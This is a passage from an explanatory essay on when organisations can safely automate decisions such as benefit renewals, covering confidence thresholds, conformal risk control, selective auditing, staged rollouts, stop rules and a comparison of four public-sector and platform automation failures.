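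The classifier also did worse on unfamiliar material. On six question sets that were not in its training data, the model was right 65% of the time, and the system could automate only 20.7% of the answers at 95% accuracy. That figure is favourable because Alves and Vermeersch chose the threshold on the same answers they used to test it. They recommend setting a higher accuracy target where errors are hard to reverse, and reviewing some high-confidence answers.

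A target of 95% would be far too low for the agency. With the figures above, a review is worthwhile once the error probability exceeds 0.74% (£4 divided by £540). The agency's scores would therefore have to distinguish files that are right 99.9% of the time from those that are right 99% of the time, but a system this accurate makes few mistakes for a classifier to learn from.

### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

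A confidence threshold that works on a sample may work partly by luck. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had language models judge which of two summaries people would prefer, aiming for 90% agreement with people. They first took the lowest threshold at which GPT-4 reached 90% on 500 labelled examples. On new examples, this approach met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 runs. They then tested thresholds one by one, from the strictest down, stopping when they could no longer be statistically confident of 90% agreement. This method, which also let cheaper models judge the cases they were confident about, met the target in 90.8% of runs and still decided 55.7% of cases automatically.

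Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a more general method. It starts from n past cases with known answers and a loss for each one. For the agency, the loss could be 1 if the system decides a file wrongly without a review, and 0 otherwise. Let R be the average loss at a given threshold, B the largest possible loss and α the limit. The method picks the least strict threshold for which

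(n × R + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Adding B accounts for the worst possible result on the next case. Suppose the agency has 10,000 checked files and wants unreviewed errors on at most 0.1% of all files. It needs (errors + 1) / 10,001 ≤ 0.001, so it can choose the least strict threshold that would have let through no more than nine errors. With fewer than 999 checked files, the agency could not meet this condition even with no errors.

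The guarantee depends on three main assumptions:

- The new case comes from the same pool as the old ones, as if someone had shuffled them all together.
- The loss has an upper limit.
- A stricter threshold never increases the loss on any case.

The guarantee is also an average over many repetitions. In a test on images of bowel growths with a limit of 10%, the results averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual results must therefore have been above the limit.

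Managers often want to limit a different figure, the error rate among the files that the system decides alone. The original theorem doesn't cover this rate, because it can rise when the threshold becomes stricter, if the extra files that go to staff are ones the system would have got right. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such figures, with a correction that stays small if removing one past case hardly affects the result. In a test that used 1,000 images to set the threshold, the estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate mobile apps, to limit how often they carry out harmful actions.

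### When the assumptions fail

Files that share a scanner, an office or an employer may go wrong together, and the sample then contains less information than its size suggests. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to decide whether other agents had completed their tasks. One collection contained many attempts at each of 32 tasks, and attempts at the same task tended to succeed or fail together. A standard method that treats every attempt as independent certified that the judge could decide 98% of the attempts with an error rate of at most 20%. When whole tasks were repeatedly redrawn at random, the error rate exceeded 20% in 17.5% of the draws, although the method promised that this would happen in at most 5%. Setting the threshold by redrawing whole tasks avoided the problem in the paper's tests. The agency could similarly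 redraw whole offices or batches of scans.

New kinds of cases cause a different problem. If a system's error rate is μ and the limit for automated cases is α, the system must pass at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the cases to people, because even a perfect confidence score can do no better than send them only errors. For the agency's unusual files, with μ at 20% and a limit of 1%, that is at least 19% of them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends calculating this minimum before anything else. Kotte also set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, and they missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. This was a severe test, since the models' average error on the new data was at least 40% and the target was 10%.

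*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes no assumptions about how the cases arise. An auditor checks every case below the confidence threshold and a random share of those above it. Each error found by a spot check raises the threshold, and each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. Suppose the agency spot-checks 5% of the high-confidence files and accepts that 20% of all errors escape. An error found by a spot check then moves the threshold 75 times as far as one found below it, partly because each spot-checked file represents 20 high-confidence files.

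In the long run, the share of errors that escape settles near the chosen level even if the cases change or the confidence score is poor, though a poor score means more auditing. The method learns from errors, so its guarantee is weak where errors are rare. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the auditor corrects every error in an audited case, which is doubtful given the experience with human reviewers.

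No threshold helps with an unrecorded divorce, because the file will probably get a high score. Spot checks can find such errors only if the auditor looks beyond the file, for instance by phoning the recipient.

### Launching in stages

An organisation can begin with a trial in which the software decides real cases but only the staff's decisions take effect. In four weeks, the agency would compare about 77,000 renewals, including some 1,500 unusual ones. Clerks should decide before they see the software's answer, and a third person should settle any disagreements. Someone should also check a sample of the cases where clerks and software agree against the law itself, because both may follow the same outdated instructions.

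The organisation should decide beforehand what result would be good enough. Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it leaves its pilot, with higher requirements for agents that act without review. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when running unsupervised.

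A trial in which decisions don't take effect can't show how recipients react to a letter or whether they manage to reply in time. The next stage should therefore be live but small. The agency can set its size according to how long an error takes to come to light. If it would hear about a wrong decision after six weeks and is willing to expose at most 1,000 people to an undiscovered defect, it should start with no more than about 170 cases a week. It should raise the cap only once it has the final results of earlier cases.

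The agency then needs a random audit sample to measure the error rate and a targeted one to check cases where errors would be most frequent or most harmful, such as stopped payments, new forms and regions with unusual data. Auditors should report the two separately, because mixing them would make the overall error rate look worse than it is. The random sample should also include cases that the system passes with high confidence. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system for checking content quality that sets its threshold by the share of bad items it may miss and still audits a sample of the items it passes automatically.

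Stop rules are easier to follow if managers write them before anyone has an interest in continuing. The agency might halt unsupervised decisions if any of these things happens:

- A reviewer finds that the system stopped a payment although the recipient had already proved that they qualified.
- The score in the sequential test reaches 20.
- Five appeals in a row succeed on the same ground.
- A tribunal or government lawyer doubts that the software's rule is lawful.
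- The audit falls more than two weeks behind.

The last condition matters because an agency without recent results doesn't know whether the others have occurred. Each rule should name someone who can stop the system the same day, and payments should continue in the meantime. Early evidence suggests that one error can signal more to come. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found that knowing a coding agent's earlier errors improved predictions of later ones. The analysis was exploratory, and the test sessions contained only 52 errors.

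Any change listed as one that could void the results should trigger a new test and, if the change is large, a return to a smaller volume. HMRC had nobody in charge of this when it expanded its Child Benefit checks. According to the National Audit Office, staff at a workshop in May 2025 agreed to move the employment check and lengthen the form, and felt empowered to decide this themselves. No single senior official was responsible for the whole operation, and nobody formally assessed the risks. The National Audit Office now recommends that HMRC reassess the risks, costs and benefits whenever it can't get the staff it planned for.

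Finally, people should get notice before a decision takes something away from them. Child Benefit is £27.05 a week for a first child in 2026–27, so four weeks' notice would cost about £108 for an ineligible family with one child. For the 9,010 claimants whom HMRC confirmed as ineligible in the first rollout, the total would be just under £1 million if each had one child, compared with estimated savings of £60 million. With notice, most of the eligible claimants could have replied before they lost any money. Notice suits a monthly benefit better than a large one-off payment to a suspected fraudster, who could disappear with the money.

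### Four incidents

The table applies the seven questions to four incidents from earlier sections. The last row gives the clearest warning that people could have seen beforehand.

| Question | HMRC's Child Benefit checks | Robodebt | Medicaid renewals | Colombian police cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible error? | An eligible family loses income | Someone must repay money they don't owe | A child loses health insurance | Criticism of the police disappears |
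| Undone in time? | Not for families who needed the money that month | Repayments yes, distress no | Coverage yes, missed treatment no | Posts yes, lost debate no |
| Who noticed, and when? | Claimants, newspapers and MPs, after about two months | Recipients and tribunals, years before it ended | Federal officials, after people had lost coverage | Users, who won 210 appeals |
| One defect, many cases? | Yes, up to 23,794 | Yes, about 433,000 people | Yes, nearly 500,000 people | Yes, every copy of the picture |
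| Unusual cases recognised? | No, some return journeys were missing | No, averaging hid uneven earnings | No, the check treated a household as one case | No, the software only compared images |
| What changed? | Later employment check, longer look-back | Many more cases, fewer questions to employers | Renewals resumed after the pandemic | A reviewer added a wrong entry |
| Who could take over? | Temporary staff with little experience | Staff, but without fortnightly pay records | State staff, one household at a time | Reviewers, one appeal at a time |
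| Warning beforehand? | The Home Office said travel records couldn't establish residence | Government lawyers raised concerns in 2014 | The written rules set higher income limits for children | None before the first removal |

These answers would still have allowed automation in some of the four cases. Robodebt should not have started, because its method of calculating debts had no proper legal basis. HMRC could have kept its data matching if it had given notice and restored the employment check. The states could have found their fault with one test family. Meta could reasonably have let software remove copies of banned images if a few successful appeals suspended an image's entry, since each error did limited harm.

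All of this is much easier to see afterwards. Organisations receive many warnings that come to nothing, and nobody collects the ones about systems that later worked well. These incidents are in the table because something went wrong, so they can't show how often the questions would have raised a false alarm. A fairer test would have people answer the questions for a mix of successful and failed systems, without knowing how each turned out.

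An organisation can also answer the right question wrongly. HMRC considered eligible claimants before the rollout, but according to the National Audit Office, it expected them to face only a small administrative burden when proving they qualified.

### Objections

Losses such as a family's month without income are hard to price, and an agency that wants to save money can choose a low figure. But officials often need only a rough range to apply the cost rule. With the agency's figures, reviewing unusual files is worthwhile if an error costs more than £33, and reviewing ordinary files is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about £6,670. Any estimate between those thresholds leads to the same decision, which is to review only the unusual files. If the plausible range crosses a threshold, officials should say so and let someone outside the project decide. The cap on severe harm doesn't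 require a price, although someone still has to choose the limit.

The objection that people may fill in a long checklist without thinking is harder to answer. A project team under pressure will learn which answers get its system approved. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can game reliability measures too, and that good scores could create a false sense of security or help justify a premature launch. Requiring a number, a date and a name for each answer makes empty answers easier to spot, but a team can still produce a number without thinking.

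Two rules would probably help. The first is to treat "don't know" as a reason to keep people checking. Under Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, departments that don't know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring one. The second is to skip the remaining questions if the worst plausible error is trivial, easy to undo and limited to a few cases, as when an agent files newsletters in the wrong folder. For other tasks, someone outside the team should recheck a few answers at random, for example by asking the person named as able to stop the system whether they know how.
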